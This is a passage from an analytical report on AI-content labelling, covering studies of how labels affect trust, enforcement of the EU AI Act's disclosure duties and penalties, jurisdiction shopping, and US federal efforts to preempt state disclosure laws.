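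Both labels lowered the rating by about 0.09, or 0.27 to 0.28 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the answers spread), which is a small to moderate effect. The wording made no detectable difference. Pawelczyk and colleagues compare this with an earlier American experiment, in which "AI-generated" lowered ratings by 0.14 standard deviations and "Manipulated" by 0.27, so wording may matter when it is blunter than "Misleading".

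The German participants had an average age of 31, and most had the highest level of schooling. Older people and those with weaker internet skills were more likely to mistake the AI images for real ones. The Commission wants its deepfake test to protect these viewers, among others, but the study included few of them.

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, asked a different question, namely whether labels help people tell true claims from false ones. They showed 1,354 people, half in the EU and half in the United States, 24 posts that each combined a claim with a picture. The claim could be true or false and the picture could be a photograph or AI-generated, with six posts for each combination. Labels had a different effect on each:

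- **False claims with AI images.** People judged 84.9% of them correctly when the image had a label and 82.1% when it did not.
- **True claims with AI images.** People who saw labels believed these claims less often.
- **False claims with ordinary photographs.** People who saw labels elsewhere believed these claims more often.
- **True claims with ordinary photographs.** Labels made no measurable difference.

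Participants seem to have treated the label as a verdict on the claim, although it concerned only the picture. To measure the overall result, the researchers used a standard score for telling two things apart,

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *H* is the share of true claims that people believe, *F* is the share of false claims that they believe, and *z* converts each share into a position on the bell curve. Someone who cannot tell true from false believes both equally often and scores 0. People who saw no labels scored 0.47, and people who saw labels scored 0.41. Given how sceptical participants were in general, this is roughly the difference between believing 41% of true claims and 24% of false ones, and believing 40% and 25%. The difference is tiny and only just statistically significant. It gives no support to the hope that labels make people better judges of truth.

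The loss of belief in true claims may be less of a mistake than it looks. If a true report of a flood carries a convincing AI picture without a label, readers take the picture as evidence and believe the report more firmly than they should. A label removes that false evidence, and belief falls. This is an error only if belief falls below the level the text alone deserves. The experiment had no posts without pictures, so it cannot show whether that happened.

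Other studies differ on how far the doubt spreads. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with a total of 11,044 people, in which labels reduced both belief in political news posts and willingness to share them, even when the claims were true. According to The Debrief, a study of more than 400 people found that disclosure made false science posts more credible and correct ones less credible. In the two experiments of *It Works When It Works*, however, labels on political images changed people's beliefs about the images' origin but not about whether the content was true, which is ideally what a label about origin should do. Nobody has yet explained why people separate origin from truth in some studies but not in others.

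### Text that persuades whoever wrote it

A further difficulty with labeling text is that a reader can check an argument without knowing who made it. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) had 1,601 Americans read messages about policy proposals. Some participants were told that an AI model had written the message, some that a human expert had, and some were told nothing about the author. About 92% of those shown a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how persuasive the messages were or on participants' willingness to share them.

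According to the questionnaire in the preprint *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects (2025)*, participants read that the information came from an "expert AI model", which is a flattering label. A plain "AI-generated" label might have weakened the message more. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content (2025)* describes an experiment with 3,861 people from a representative British sample. An AI label on a news article made readers think it less accurate and take less interest in the policy it described, but did not change their support for the policy.

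Text labels can still be useful despite these results. Readers may want to know that nobody has checked an article, and the EU's exception for reviewed text is based on that idea. But a government that relied on labels alone to counter AI-written propaganda would probably be disappointed.

### What labels do to posts without one

If people get used to labels on AI content, they may start to trust unlabeled content more. This idea comes from research on fact-checking, where warnings on some false headlines made people slightly more likely to believe false headlines without warnings. This "implied truth effect" was about a third as large as the warnings' effect on the headlines that carried them.

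AI labels seem to produce a similar but weaker effect. In the German experiment, people who had seen labels rated the unlabelled images 0.019 higher on the scale from 0 to 1, about a fifth of the label's direct effect. The larger study of political news posts also found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic, while *It Works When It Works* found only limited evidence of this.

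As a rough calculation, suppose a feed contains 100 fakes and the platform labels 33. On the German figures, the labels lower the ratings of those 33 by 0.091 each, or 3.0 in total, and raise the ratings of the other 67 by 0.019 each, or about 1.3 in total. Labelling still does more good than harm. The side effect would outweigh the benefit only if the platform labelled fewer than about 17 of the 100.

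The break-even point may be lower. When Pawelczyk and colleagues analysed genuine and AI images separately, the added trust was significant only for the genuine ones, where it is welcome, although the study was too small to show that the two effects differ. The break-even point could also be higher, because the calculation treats all fakes as equally harmful. If platforms mostly miss the convincing fakes, the most harmful ones gain credibility.

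Wrong labels can also do harm. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, a false warning made participants more inclined to think a genuine video was fake and cut the guilt rating from 2.18 to 1.29. In the third, a false warning had no significant effect on either measure. Guilty people could exploit false warnings, which is one reason China's ban on forged labels makes sense. The general reminder that deepfakes exist also made participants less willing to rely on the genuine confession, and it did not help them recognise the fake. Clark and Lewandowsky therefore advise against general warnings.

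Participants in the labelling experiments were suspicious of labels even when these were correct. Höltervennhoff and colleagues showed one group only correct labels, yet 67% of that group said they had noticed AI images without a label, and 49% thought some human-made images were wrongly labelled. Even so, three quarters of all participants who had seen labels wanted them on real platforms.

### Why creators may prefer not to disclose

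A label that makes viewers doubt a post can also shrink its creator's audience. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite two 2026 studies, by Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer and by Carney, Riveros and Tully, which report that engagement (likes, comments, shares and similar reactions) can fall when content carries an AI label. On most platforms, engagement helps decide how many people see a post. Politicians have a similar reason to hesitate to label AI content. In Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024), the New York University researcher Scott Brennen reports that labels hurt candidates who used generative AI.

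Several experiments found no such penalty. The review in *Unspectacular Feed (2026)* concludes that plain AI labels barely change people's intention to engage, and both Gallegos and colleagues and *It Works When It Works* found the same for the intentions they measured. *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions (2025)* showed 105 participants labels with little, moderate or a lot of detail. More detail made the labels seem more transparent and did not reduce engagement. But the experiment compared short labels with long ones, so it shows only that adding information to an existing label does little to reduce engagement.

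Most of these studies asked people what they would do, which is a poor guide to what they do while scrolling. A small effect that no survey of a few hundred people could detect may also matter to a business that depends on views. The size of the penalty therefore remains uncertain, and it probably varies with the subject. People in the study of 105 engaged more with low-stakes images than with high-stakes ones, whatever the label.

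Even a small penalty creates a bad incentive, because it falls on people who disclose. Suppose two agencies each make a synthetic advertisement. One switches on the platform's AI label and loses a few per cent of its viewers. The other leaves the label off, and the platform's software may never detect that the advertisement is synthetic. The second agency keeps its viewers and benefits from the slightly greater trust that people place in unlabelled posts.

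People may react less negatively to AI-generated content when its creator explains why they used AI. *Unspectacular Feed* describes an experiment by Li and Lu on news pictures, in which people reacted better when the publisher said it had used AI to protect someone's privacy than when it cited costs or gave only a simple notice. Real photographs still earned more trust than the AI pictures, whichever notice was given.

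If labels discourage people from sharing fabricated war footage, they will also discourage people from sharing an honest charity's reconstruction of the same war. *Unspectacular Feed* suggests that labels warning about harm, such as a notice that content may mislead, might avoid this problem. These discourage the sharing of misinformation better than a label that only says AI made the content, and they need not apply to harmless posts. But someone has to judge each post before calling it misleading, whereas a platform can add an "AI-generated" label by detecting a machine-readable mark.

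### The broadcasters' warning about "banner blindness"

On 17 June 2026, eight European media associations told the Commission that its draft Guidelines would teach audiences to overlook AI labels, just as web users learned long ago to overlook anything that resembles an advertising banner (egta, *Joint letter to the European Commission on the AI Act draft Guidelines*, 2026). The signatories include associations that represent private television and radio, the European Broadcasting Union, which represents public broadcasters, and egta, which represents companies that sell advertising time.

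The associations argued that the draft test for a deepfake was so broad that it would catch fictional and harmless material. They objected that it covered "realistic" content as well as content about existing subjects, and that it took the most easily misled viewer as its standard. If many harmless programmes carried labels, they argued, viewers would become desensitised and miss the label on a real deception. They also feared that constant labels would make trustworthy channels look unreliable, and they asked the Commission not to require labels that stay on screen.

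The Commission kept both parts of the test in its final Guidelines. It considers plausible inventions a major source of deception and disinformation, and a standard based on the average viewer would leave the most easily misled viewers without a warning.

The final text gives broadcasters more flexibility on smaller matters. It does not count insignificant changes of substance or technical corrections as deepfakes, so an editor can remove a passer-by from the background without creating one. It also calls for repeated labels only where possible.

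The first step of the associations' argument is largely right. Even an avatar of a chief executive congratulating staff needs a label, although mistaking it for the real person would harm hardly anyone. Suppose that 20 videos in a feed would seriously mislead people. If a narrow rule labels those 20 and 80 others, one in five labelled videos is seriously misleading. If a broad rule labels 1,000 videos, including the same 20, only one in fifty is, and viewers have much less reason to stop and think when they see a label.

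Yet the narrow rule has a drawback that the letter doesn't mention. People who see labels on some AI content seem to trust unlabelled content slightly more. Under a narrow rule, the unlabelled videos would include 900 more synthetic ones, and older viewers might take many of them for real. The choice depends on whether viewers more often ignore a label or wrongly trust a video because it has no label. Experiments have found that this misplaced trust is small, but they have hardly measured how often viewers ignore labels.

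### What is known about repeated notices

The experiments on AI labels were short. German participants saw three labels in a session of about ten minutes, and participants in the British deepfake study saw one video. Höltervennhoff and colleagues leave the effect of repeated exposure to future research. They report that many of the 18 people in their discussion groups had never noticed AI labels, even on platforms that already used them. This might reflect habituation, but people would also miss labels hidden in a post's description.

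Web browser warnings are a well-measured comparison for AI labels. *Alice in Warningland* (2013), by Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt, recorded responses to more than 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Users clicked past about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious and fraudulent websites, and about a quarter of Chrome's. They clicked past 70% of Chrome's warnings about faulty security certificates, which often appear on harmless sites, but a third of Firefox's equivalent warnings. People evidently do not learn to ignore all warnings, and both design and relevance affect whether they pay attention.

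AI labels are probably easier to ignore than browser warnings, but the browser figures cannot show by how much. A browser warning blocks the page until the user decides what to do. People can ignore an AI label without doing anything, so researchers cannot count how often they do. Browser warnings also signal danger, whereas an accurate AI label can appear on a harmless picture.

Health warnings on social media show how easily a broad rule can weaken a label. Sekwenz cites an analysis of TikTok's COVID-19 labels, which found that 37.3% of the videos examined were benign but carried a warning, while 7.7% were harmful or misleading and carried none.

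### When another notice adds something

Stacked notices should be judged individually, because some give people information that no other notice provides. An additional notice is useful if it serves a different purpose, reaches a different audience or appears at a different moment.

The advertising notice on the supplement film tells viewers that it is an ad, and the AI label tells them that it contains AI-generated content, so removing either would leave viewers without one of those facts. Reminders in companion chatbots serve a third purpose, which is to interrupt long conversations.

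Unlike labels, machine-readable marks are meant for software, so a file can carry several without taking up any of an ordinary viewer's attention. The argument about banner blindness applies only to notices that people see or hear.

A label repeated after an advertising break and one that a platform writes into a downloaded file both appear at a different time from the first label, so they reach people who missed it. But a second identical label adds nothing for a person who watches the whole 30 seconds.

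Some layers of labeling fail on all three counts. Viewers in Los Angeles who see the American notice about the synthetic performer learn nothing new from the European "AI-generated" label. A single combined notice would inform them just as well, and the study of label detail suggests that a longer label would do little to reduce engagement with the ad.

In Shanghai, the app's notice that the film "may be" AI-generated is worse than redundant because it conflicts with the definite label in the picture. No experiment described here tested conflicting notices, but a high share of people suspected errors even when the labels were correct, which suggests that a visible inconsistency would increase suspicion.

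All these notices also leave out what matters most to a potential buyer, which is that nobody in the film has ever taken the capsules. A label reading "This customer is fictional" would make that clear.

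## Do companies choose lenient jurisdictions, and is enforcement uneven?

Enforcement of the EU's disclosure duties is uneven. Germany has had a supervisor for the AI Act since 29 July 2026, but Denmark had nobody in charge of the transparency rules when they took effect on 2 August. There is much less evidence that companies exploit such gaps. No public case appears to show a company moving to escape an AI disclosure duty, and companies that kept AI features out of the EU have mostly blamed privacy or competition law.

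Forum shopping means choosing where to be established or supervised to face a more lenient authority. Regulatory arbitrage means arranging products, tools or distribution so that a stricter rule does not apply. A company that ignores a rule does neither, so the many unlabelled AI accounts on TikTok are evidence of weak compliance rather than of either practice.

### Who supervises whom

Forum shopping works only if a company's location determines its supervisor.

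| Rules | Supervisor | Can a company choose? |
|---|---|---|
| Audiovisual directive | The state where the broadcaster or video platform is established | Yes, by moving its head office and editorial decisions |
| Digital Services Act, platforms below 45 million EU users | The state of the main establishment | Yes, by moving that establishment |
| Digital Services Act, very large platforms | The Commission, for the strictest duties | No |
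| AI Act, systems built on the same group's general-purpose model or embedded in a very large platform | The AI Office, a department of the Commission | Hardly |
| AI Act, everyone else | National market surveillance authorities | Not formally, but location matters in practice |

Television has the longest history of disputes over companies choosing lenient jurisdictions. Swedish law bans alcohol advertising on television, but two channels broadcasting to Sweden from Britain carried it. In 2018 the European Commission refused to let Sweden apply its ban to them, because Sweden had not shown that they had settled in Britain to avoid it. Later that year, a revision of the Audiovisual Media Services Directive made such cases easier for states to win by removing the need to prove intent. Broadcasters have little to gain from moving within the EU to avoid AI labels, because Article 50 of the AI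 Act is the same in every member state.

Under the Digital Services Act, a platform with fewer than 45 million EU users answers mainly to the regulator in the EU country where it is based, which is Ireland for many American companies. Above that threshold, the Commission supervises the duties on systemic risk, including the marking of deepfakes. Instagram is above the threshold, so moving its EU base from Dublin to Lisbon would change almost nothing about who supervises these duties.

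The AI Act follows EU product safety law, in which each member state polices its own market wherever the maker is based. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* lists the national authorities' powers, which include monitoring systems remotely, accessing a provider's documentation, data sets and source code, ordering corrections, and imposing penalties. If an authority restricts a system because it poses a risk and breaches Article 50, it must notify the other authorities. They must then restrict the system too, unless one of them or the Commission objects within three months. A provider therefore gains less from a lenient home authority than it would under a home-country rule, which would leave enforcement to the state where the provider is based.

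The AI Office is the exception to national supervision. Originally, it had sole charge of a system only if the same company had developed both the system and its underlying general-purpose model. The July amendments extended this to companies in the same group, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Without that change, a company could have avoided the AI Office and been supervised by a national authority instead by putting its model in one subsidiary and its chatbot in another. The AI Office checks whether deployers meet their duties only where the maker of the model and system also deploys the system.

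The AI Office checks the marks applied by the maker of the generator behind the supplement advertisement if that company also trained the underlying general-purpose model. The French authorities check the Paris agency's label. German authorities could also object to an unlabelled film that Germans see, but they would need French help to investigate the agency and collect a fine. An agency in a country with no working authority is therefore safer from enforcement in practice, although the law gives it no right to choose its supervisor.

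American state laws make it harder for companies to choose a lenient jurisdiction. New York, for example, can act over an advertisement shown in the state wherever the advertiser has its offices.

### What happened when Ireland was in charge

EU data protection law is the best-measured example of a system in which a company's location determines its supervisor. Since 2018, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given each company that operates across the EU one lead authority, in the member state where it has its main establishment. For Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok, that state is Ireland.

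In 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, calculated that Ireland had left 98% of the major cross-border cases referred to it unresolved. The Irish regulator rejected the criticism, but its record on fines also suggests leniency. It proposed fining WhatsApp €30 million to €50 million. Authorities in other states objected, and the European Data Protection Board, on which they all sit, ordered Ireland to reconsider. The final fine was €225 million. When Meta unlawfully transferred Europeans' data to the United States, Ireland proposed no fine. After the Board intervened, Ireland fined Meta €1.2 billion.

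Ireland has nevertheless imposed more in GDPR fines than any other state. By January 2026 the law firm DLA Piper had counted €7.1 billion in GDPR fines across Europe, including €4.04 billion from Ireland. A company that went to Dublin for lenient supervision would have delayed enforcement but not escaped it. The biggest companies probably did not go there for that reason anyway. Google and Facebook set up in Dublin years before the GDPR, and low taxes and the English language explain their choice at least as well.

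TikTok is the closest thing to a documented case of a company switching regulators. When the Dutch authority began investigating it, TikTok had no head office in the EU, so any national authority could act. TikTok then established itself in Ireland during the investigation. The Dutch authority kept only the part of the case about a past breach, fining TikTok €750,000 for giving Dutch children a privacy notice in English, and passed the rest to the Irish authority. Ireland still fined TikTok €345 million in 2023, in a separate case about children's data.

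A provider cannot repeat TikTok's move under the AI Act, because setting up in one member state does not remove the other states' powers. The Act's weakness is that many states were slow to appoint authorities to use those powers.

### How many authorities can act

EU member states had to appoint their AI Act authorities by 2 August 2025. As of 17 June 2026, nine had appointed both kinds of authority the Act requires, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act. Another 12 had made partial progress, and six (Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece) had appointed none.

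That count needs two corrections for Article 50. Germany had only a draft law in June, but its Federal Network Agency has since become both the supervisor and the central complaints body, according to Telecompaper's *Federal Network Agency takes central role in AI Regulation monitoring*. Denmark was among the nine, but B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reports that its ministry said in August it was still working out who would supervise the transparency rules. A Danish bill on supervision had lapsed because of the March election. The total is therefore still nine, a third of the member states. Other states may have caught up since the summer, and a designated authority may not yet have the staff to investigate anyone.

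Other counts measure different things:

- **Contact points.** The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found in March that the Commission's list contained eight national contact points out of 27. The Commission marked three of those, in Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain, as awaiting a final national decision.
- **Regulators.** Cabas Arráiz (2026), in *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?*, mapped 72 bodies in 30 European countries on 1 September, including 41 market surveillance authorities. The map also classifies countries by their planned supervisor, so it is a poor guide to how many authorities can already act.

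Cabas Arráiz also found that two thirds of the countries divide their powers among several regulators. Ireland has appointed 15. Specialist regulators know their industries, but someone who wants to report an unlabelled deepfake has to find the right one.

Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach may complain. In Denmark, however, the chair of the Data Ethics Council, Johan Busse, told B.T. that a citizen who found an unlabelled deepfake had no real way to do so. The Danish industry federation objected that companies had to comply at once but had no authority they could turn to for guidance. The AI Office has opened a public complaints tool, but it covers only matters under the Office's exclusive control, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese financial outlet Yicai. The tool would not help a Dane who objected to an advertisement by a Danish agency.

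Court action partly substitutes for supervision. Since August, consumer organisations that qualify under EU law have been able to bring collective actions over breaches of the AI Act. In principle they can do so even where no supervisor exists, but they have to pay for the case and gather the evidence themselves.

The Commission can take a state that misses the deadline to court. In May 2025, it referred five states to the Court of Justice for failing to appoint or empower their regulators under the Digital Services Act. Such cases take years. *One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations* (Schrepel, 2026) mapped national AI laws and bills since 2021 and concluded that uneven enforcement now tests the single market more than differing national rules do.

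### Enforcement so far

No authority appears to have announced a fine or a formal case under Article 50 by early December 2026. That is weak evidence of leniency, because the duties are only four months old and makers of older generators had until 2 December to start marking. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about safety incidents, not about marks or labels. Staff numbers may also hold enforcement back. The AI safety unit in the Commission's AI Office has about 40 people, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), although it does not necessarily handle disclosure.

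There appear to be no public cases under the new American disclosure laws either, including California's AI Transparency Act and New York's law on synthetic performers, which are also only a few months old. By contrast, China's regulators began issuing warnings and removing apps within three months after their labelling rules took effect.

The Digital Services Act has produced the most relevant European cases. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the Act. One of the three breaches concerned a misleading label. X sold a blue badge that had once meant it had verified an account's owner, and users could no longer tell which accounts were genuine. The other two concerned X's advertising archive and researchers' access to data. None of the three involved AI, but the decision shows that the Commission will punish a platform whose own labels deceive people.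 The fine came almost two years after the Commission opened the case.

The Commission opened another investigation into X in January 2026, after people had used its chatbot Grok to undress women and children in photographs. It is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks before adding Grok to the platform. Ireland's data protection regulator began its own inquiry in February. A missing label was not the main problem. The AI Act has prohibited systems that generate such material since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*.

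The Commission came closest to examining AI labels in March 2024, when it asked eight large platforms and search engines how they handled the risks of generative AI, including deepfakes that could mislead voters. No decision on labelling appears to have followed.

National and federal authorities have relied on older laws. Italy's competition authority investigated the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025 for failing to warn users clearly that its chatbot could invent answers, and closed the case after DeepSeek promised better warnings. The case concerned accuracy, not whether users knew they were talking to AI. In the United States, the political consultant Steve Kramer arranged calls in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice told New Hampshire voters not to vote in the January 2024 primary. The federal communications regulator fined him $6 million for falsifying the caller's number, but a state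 jury acquitted him of the criminal charges.

### What a breach could cost

For a breach of Article 50, the maximum fine depends on the company's worldwide annual turnover, *T*:

- for a large company, the higher of €15 million and 3% of *T*;
- for a small or medium-sized one, the lower of the two.

For large companies, the 3% limit exceeds €15 million once turnover passes €500 million. The table applies these rules and two American ones to invented companies.

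| Law | Case | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50 | Large company, turnover €1 billion | Up to €30 million |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Small company, turnover €10 million | Up to €300,000 |
| California AI Transparency Act | One violation a day for 60 days, at $5,000 each | $300,000 |
| New York synthetic performer law | Ten advertisements, $1,000 for the first violation and $5,000 for each later one | $46,000 |

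The European figures are ceilings, and authorities must keep each fine proportionate, so a first offence would normally cost far less. California's penalty is a fixed amount for each day of violation. Even if a dollar were worth a euro, a provider would have to break the Californian law for 6,000 days, or more than 16 years, to owe €30 million. EU member states must also adopt the penalty rules before their authorities can use them.

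The American totals depend on how a court counts violations. In California, each day of non-compliance is a separate violation, according to Duane Morris. If a missing mark and a missing detection tool also counted separately, the penalty for 60 days would be $600,000. In New York, a court might impose only $1,000 if it treated the ten advertisements as a single campaign, or far more than $46,000 if it counted every broadcast. Such penalties can grow quickly. In 2022 a judge in Washington State fined Meta $24.7 million, or $30,000 for each of 822 violations of a law that requires companies to disclose who buys political advertisements.

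Private claims could cost companies more than either state's penalties. The AI Transparency Act leaves enforcement to public authorities, but under California's SB 243, a user harmed by a companion chatbot operator's breach can claim at least $1,000 per violation. Ten thousand such users could together claim at least $10 million.

In Europe, the maximum fine rises sharply when a company no longer counts as small or medium-sized. A company with 240 employees and a turnover of €50 million faces a maximum of €1.5 million. If it hires 20 more people and stays above the employee limit long enough to lose its status, the maximum rises to €15 million. The July amendments extended some of the Act's relief to small mid-caps, which the Future of Privacy Forum describes as companies with fewer than 750 employees and a turnover of up to €150 million. However, the European Commission applies the lower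 maximum only to small and medium-sized companies. For mid-caps, it asks authorities only to consider their interests when setting fines.

For a small agency, the chance of being caught matters more than the maximum fine. An agency with a turnover of €5 million risks at most €150,000. If it thinks the chance of paying that much is one in a hundred, its expected fine is €1,500, which could easily be less than the value of the viewers it expects to lose by labelling a film. Where no enforcement authority exists, the expected fine is close to zero.

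### Features that companies kept out of Europe

Several technology companies have withheld products from the EU or released them late, but they have rarely given AI disclosure as the reason.

| Product | What happened in the EU | Main stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbot Bard | Arrived in July 2023, almost four months after the US and British launch | Data protection questions from the Irish regulator |
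| Meta's AI assistant | Arrived in March 2025, after a pause of nine months | Data protection, especially training on users' posts |
| Apple Intelligence on the iPhone | Arrived in April 2025, about five months late | The Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law |
| Meta's Llama models that process images | Licence excluded EU companies from 2024 | "Unpredictable" European regulation, chiefly data protection |
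| Political advertising on Google and Meta | Stopped in autumn 2025 | EU rules on political advertising |

The first four cases date from before Article 50 began to apply, so they cannot show how companies respond to it. Companies also have a reason to blame regulation for delays that may have other causes, such as unfinished translations or a shortage of computing power.

Political advertising is the clearest case in which a transparency law drove companies out of a market. The EU regulation requires a label on each political advertisement and records of who paid for it and how the advertiser chose its audience. Google and Meta avoided these duties by ending political advertising on their platforms in the EU. Google complained of legal uncertainty and a very broad definition of political advertising, while Meta called the requirements unworkable. The regulation also restricts the use of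 personal data for targeting, so it is impossible to tell how much of their decisions was due to the labels alone. Europeans now see fewer paid political messages on the two companies' platforms, but politicians' ordinary posts continue.

AI companies are less likely to react to Article 50 in the same way, because generating text and images is the whole product for many of them, whereas political advertising was a small part of Google's and Meta's business. They seem more inclined to vary the visible label by region, as ByteDance seems to do with some of its services.

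### Tools and people outside the rules

Open models offer another way around the marking duty, because Article 50 does not bind a developer who publishes only a model. The Commission only encourages such developers to build in marks, according to an analysis by the law firm Bird & Bird, published by Conventus Law. Someone who downloads such a model and runs it on their own computer can leave the marks out. In the first version of the image generator Stable Diffusion, users could turn off the watermark by deleting one line of code.

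Developers were publishing open models long before Article 50 existed, and there is no evidence that anyone now publishes a model without a finished system in order to avoid marking. Whatever the motive, an unmarked picture made on a home computer looks to viewers like any other picture.

A company could also pass content to someone who has no duty to label it. The Commission has closed some of these routes. A company that uses freelancers under its control remains the deployer, so it cannot shift responsibility to the person who typed the prompt. The company should also take proportionate steps, for example through its contracts with distributors, to make sure the label is still there when people see the film.

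The rules leave a wider gap for private individuals. According to the Bird & Bird analysis, the Commission's May draft of the Guidelines denied the personal-use exception to someone who shares a deepfake of a local mayor to criticise policy. The final text gives more leeway to people who post in a personal capacity. A campaign that makes a deepfake and hands it to volunteers is still responsible for labelling it, but a supporter who makes one alone and unpaid may not be, even if the two videos look identical.

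The cheapest legal way to reduce exposure to fines is probably outsourcing, since a brand that leaves the use of AI to its agency is not a deployer. Suppose the supplement brand has a turnover of €1 billion and the Paris agency €5 million. If the brand made the film itself and left out the label, the maximum fine would be €30 million. If the agency did the same, the maximum would be €150,000. An agency owned by the brand would offer much less protection, because the fine would probably be based on the whole group's turnover. The brand would also have to give up control over the use of AI, which many marketing departments would dislike. Advertisers already hire agencies for other reasons, so an authority would struggle to prove that any of them did so to reduce a possible fine.

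## Which legal changes would cut duplication, and at what cost?

Most reforms under debate would remove few duplicate AI labels. In the United States, the dispute over state AI laws is mainly about the safety of the most powerful models, and the EU's simplification drive has left the duties in Article 50 of the AI Act in place. Shared technical standards would do more, because one mark could then satisfy several laws without giving viewers less information.

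The supplement advertisement attracts twelve AI disclosure duties by January 2027. The table counts how many of them each change would remove.

| Change | Duties removed | What happens to them |
|---|---|---|
| Federal law displaces state disclosure laws and puts nothing in their place | 5 | California's marks and tool, both performer notices and the platform's display duty disappear |
| Federal law replaces them with national versions | 1 | The New York and California notices become one |
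| California accepts EU marks and tools | 2 | The maker of the generator complies once |
| The EU merges its digital laws | 0 | The four EU duties on the film each do a different job |
| All laws refer to the same technical standard | 0 | The duties remain, but one mark and one tool meet several |
| Labels only where viewers could be misled | 0 | The invented customer misleads viewers, so her label stays |

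Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what the duplicated duties cost companies, so both sides argue about the burden without figures.

### Federal agencies against state laws

Under the Constitution, valid federal law displaces conflicting state law, which is known as preemption. Congress can expressly bar states from regulating a subject. Where it has not, courts still set aside a state rule if nobody can obey both it and a federal rule, or if it obstructs the purpose of a federal statute. State rules on AI labels do not conflict with a federal labeling law because none exists.

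A president cannot displace state laws by decree. Donald Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025, the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), therefore works through federal agencies. Trump argued that 50 sets of rules make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups, and that some states regulate beyond their borders. He gave four agencies a task:

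- The Justice Department had to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had until March 2026 to list "onerous" state laws, including any that may compel companies to disclose information in breach of the Constitution.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) then had to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would displace conflicting state rules.
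- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, had to explain when its own statute displaces state laws that make AI models alter truthful output.

Under the order, states on the Commerce list would also lose part of a federal broadband fund, and agencies may tie other grants to a promise not to enforce the listed laws while the grant lasts. Such a promise would only suspend a labelling duty, so a company could face it again when the grant ended. In *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025), the law firm ZwillGen expected transparency rules to be among the targets and stressed that state laws stay enforceable until a court or Congress intervenes.

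The FCC's task bears most directly on disclosure, but it has not produced a federal standard. The FCC's 90 days start only when Commerce publishes the list, so a delay at Commerce also delays the FCC. It is also doubtful that Congress gave the FCC, which regulates telephone, radio and television, power over AI models. A standard "for AI models" might cover reports on safety testing but not labels on films.

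LawAI, a legal research group, expects the Justice Department's task force to rely partly on the Constitution's implied limits on state laws that burden interstate commerce. California's marking duty is open to this argument because it is not limited to content made or seen in the state. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's welfare standards for pork sold in the state, most of which came from elsewhere. The ruling better supports SB 1050, which covers advertisements shown in California, than a marking duty with no such limit. No federal suit against a state's AI labelling law appears to have followed. A different task force, which the Justice Department formed in November 2026, is meant to coordinate the department's own civil and criminal cases involving AI, according to Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates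 new task force to police AI misuse*.

The FTC issued its draft statement on 1 July, more than three months late. It argues that a company deceives consumers if it distorts its system's answers to serve undisclosed ideological aims, and that federal law overrides state laws that conflict with this. Its example is Colorado's AI Act, which banned algorithmic discrimination. Sequeira (2026) points out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado had already repealed those rules.

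The draft gives no obvious ground for challenging labels, because a truthful notice that AI made a film distorts nothing. But the draft would add a disclosure duty. According to the law firm Reed Smith, companies can avoid a deception charge by disclosing repeatedly, clearly and conspicuously that their systems put certain objectives above what users ask for. A company running a companion chatbot in California could then have to give a child a notice that the chatbot is a machine, a reminder every three hours and a federal notice about what the system prioritizes. Steptoe, another law firm, notes that the FTC might consider a company deceptive for steering its system's answers, even if it did so to comply with a state law. The company could still comply with both the state law and the FTC, but only by adding a notice.

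The EFF (2026), a digital rights group, asked the FTC to withdraw the draft. It argued that the draft would violate the First Amendment by making the FTC the judge of which AI answers are accurate enough, and that the disclaimers would make this worse. It also argued that the FTC cannot displace state laws that Congress has left in place. This last point is the hardest for the FTC to answer, because a policy statement does not bind courts, and since 2024 courts have had to interpret statutes without deferring to the agencies that apply them. Comments closed on 31 July, and the FTC does not appear to have issued a final version.

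State legislatures acted before the outcome was known. Six months after the order, they were increasingly regulating AI, according to the Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging* (2026). In September, California widened its marking duty.

### What Congress might displace

A few words in a federal bill can determine whether it affects AI labels. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", as reported in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. New York's and California's notice requirements for synthetic performers would probably survive because they concern the use of AI in advertising, not model development.

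It is less clear whether the freeze would cover California's marking duty. The duty governs what a finished generator must do, but a watermark that developers train into the model is part of the model's development. The freeze might therefore end California's requirement for these marks, which viewers never see and the EU requires anyway, but leave both performer notices in force.

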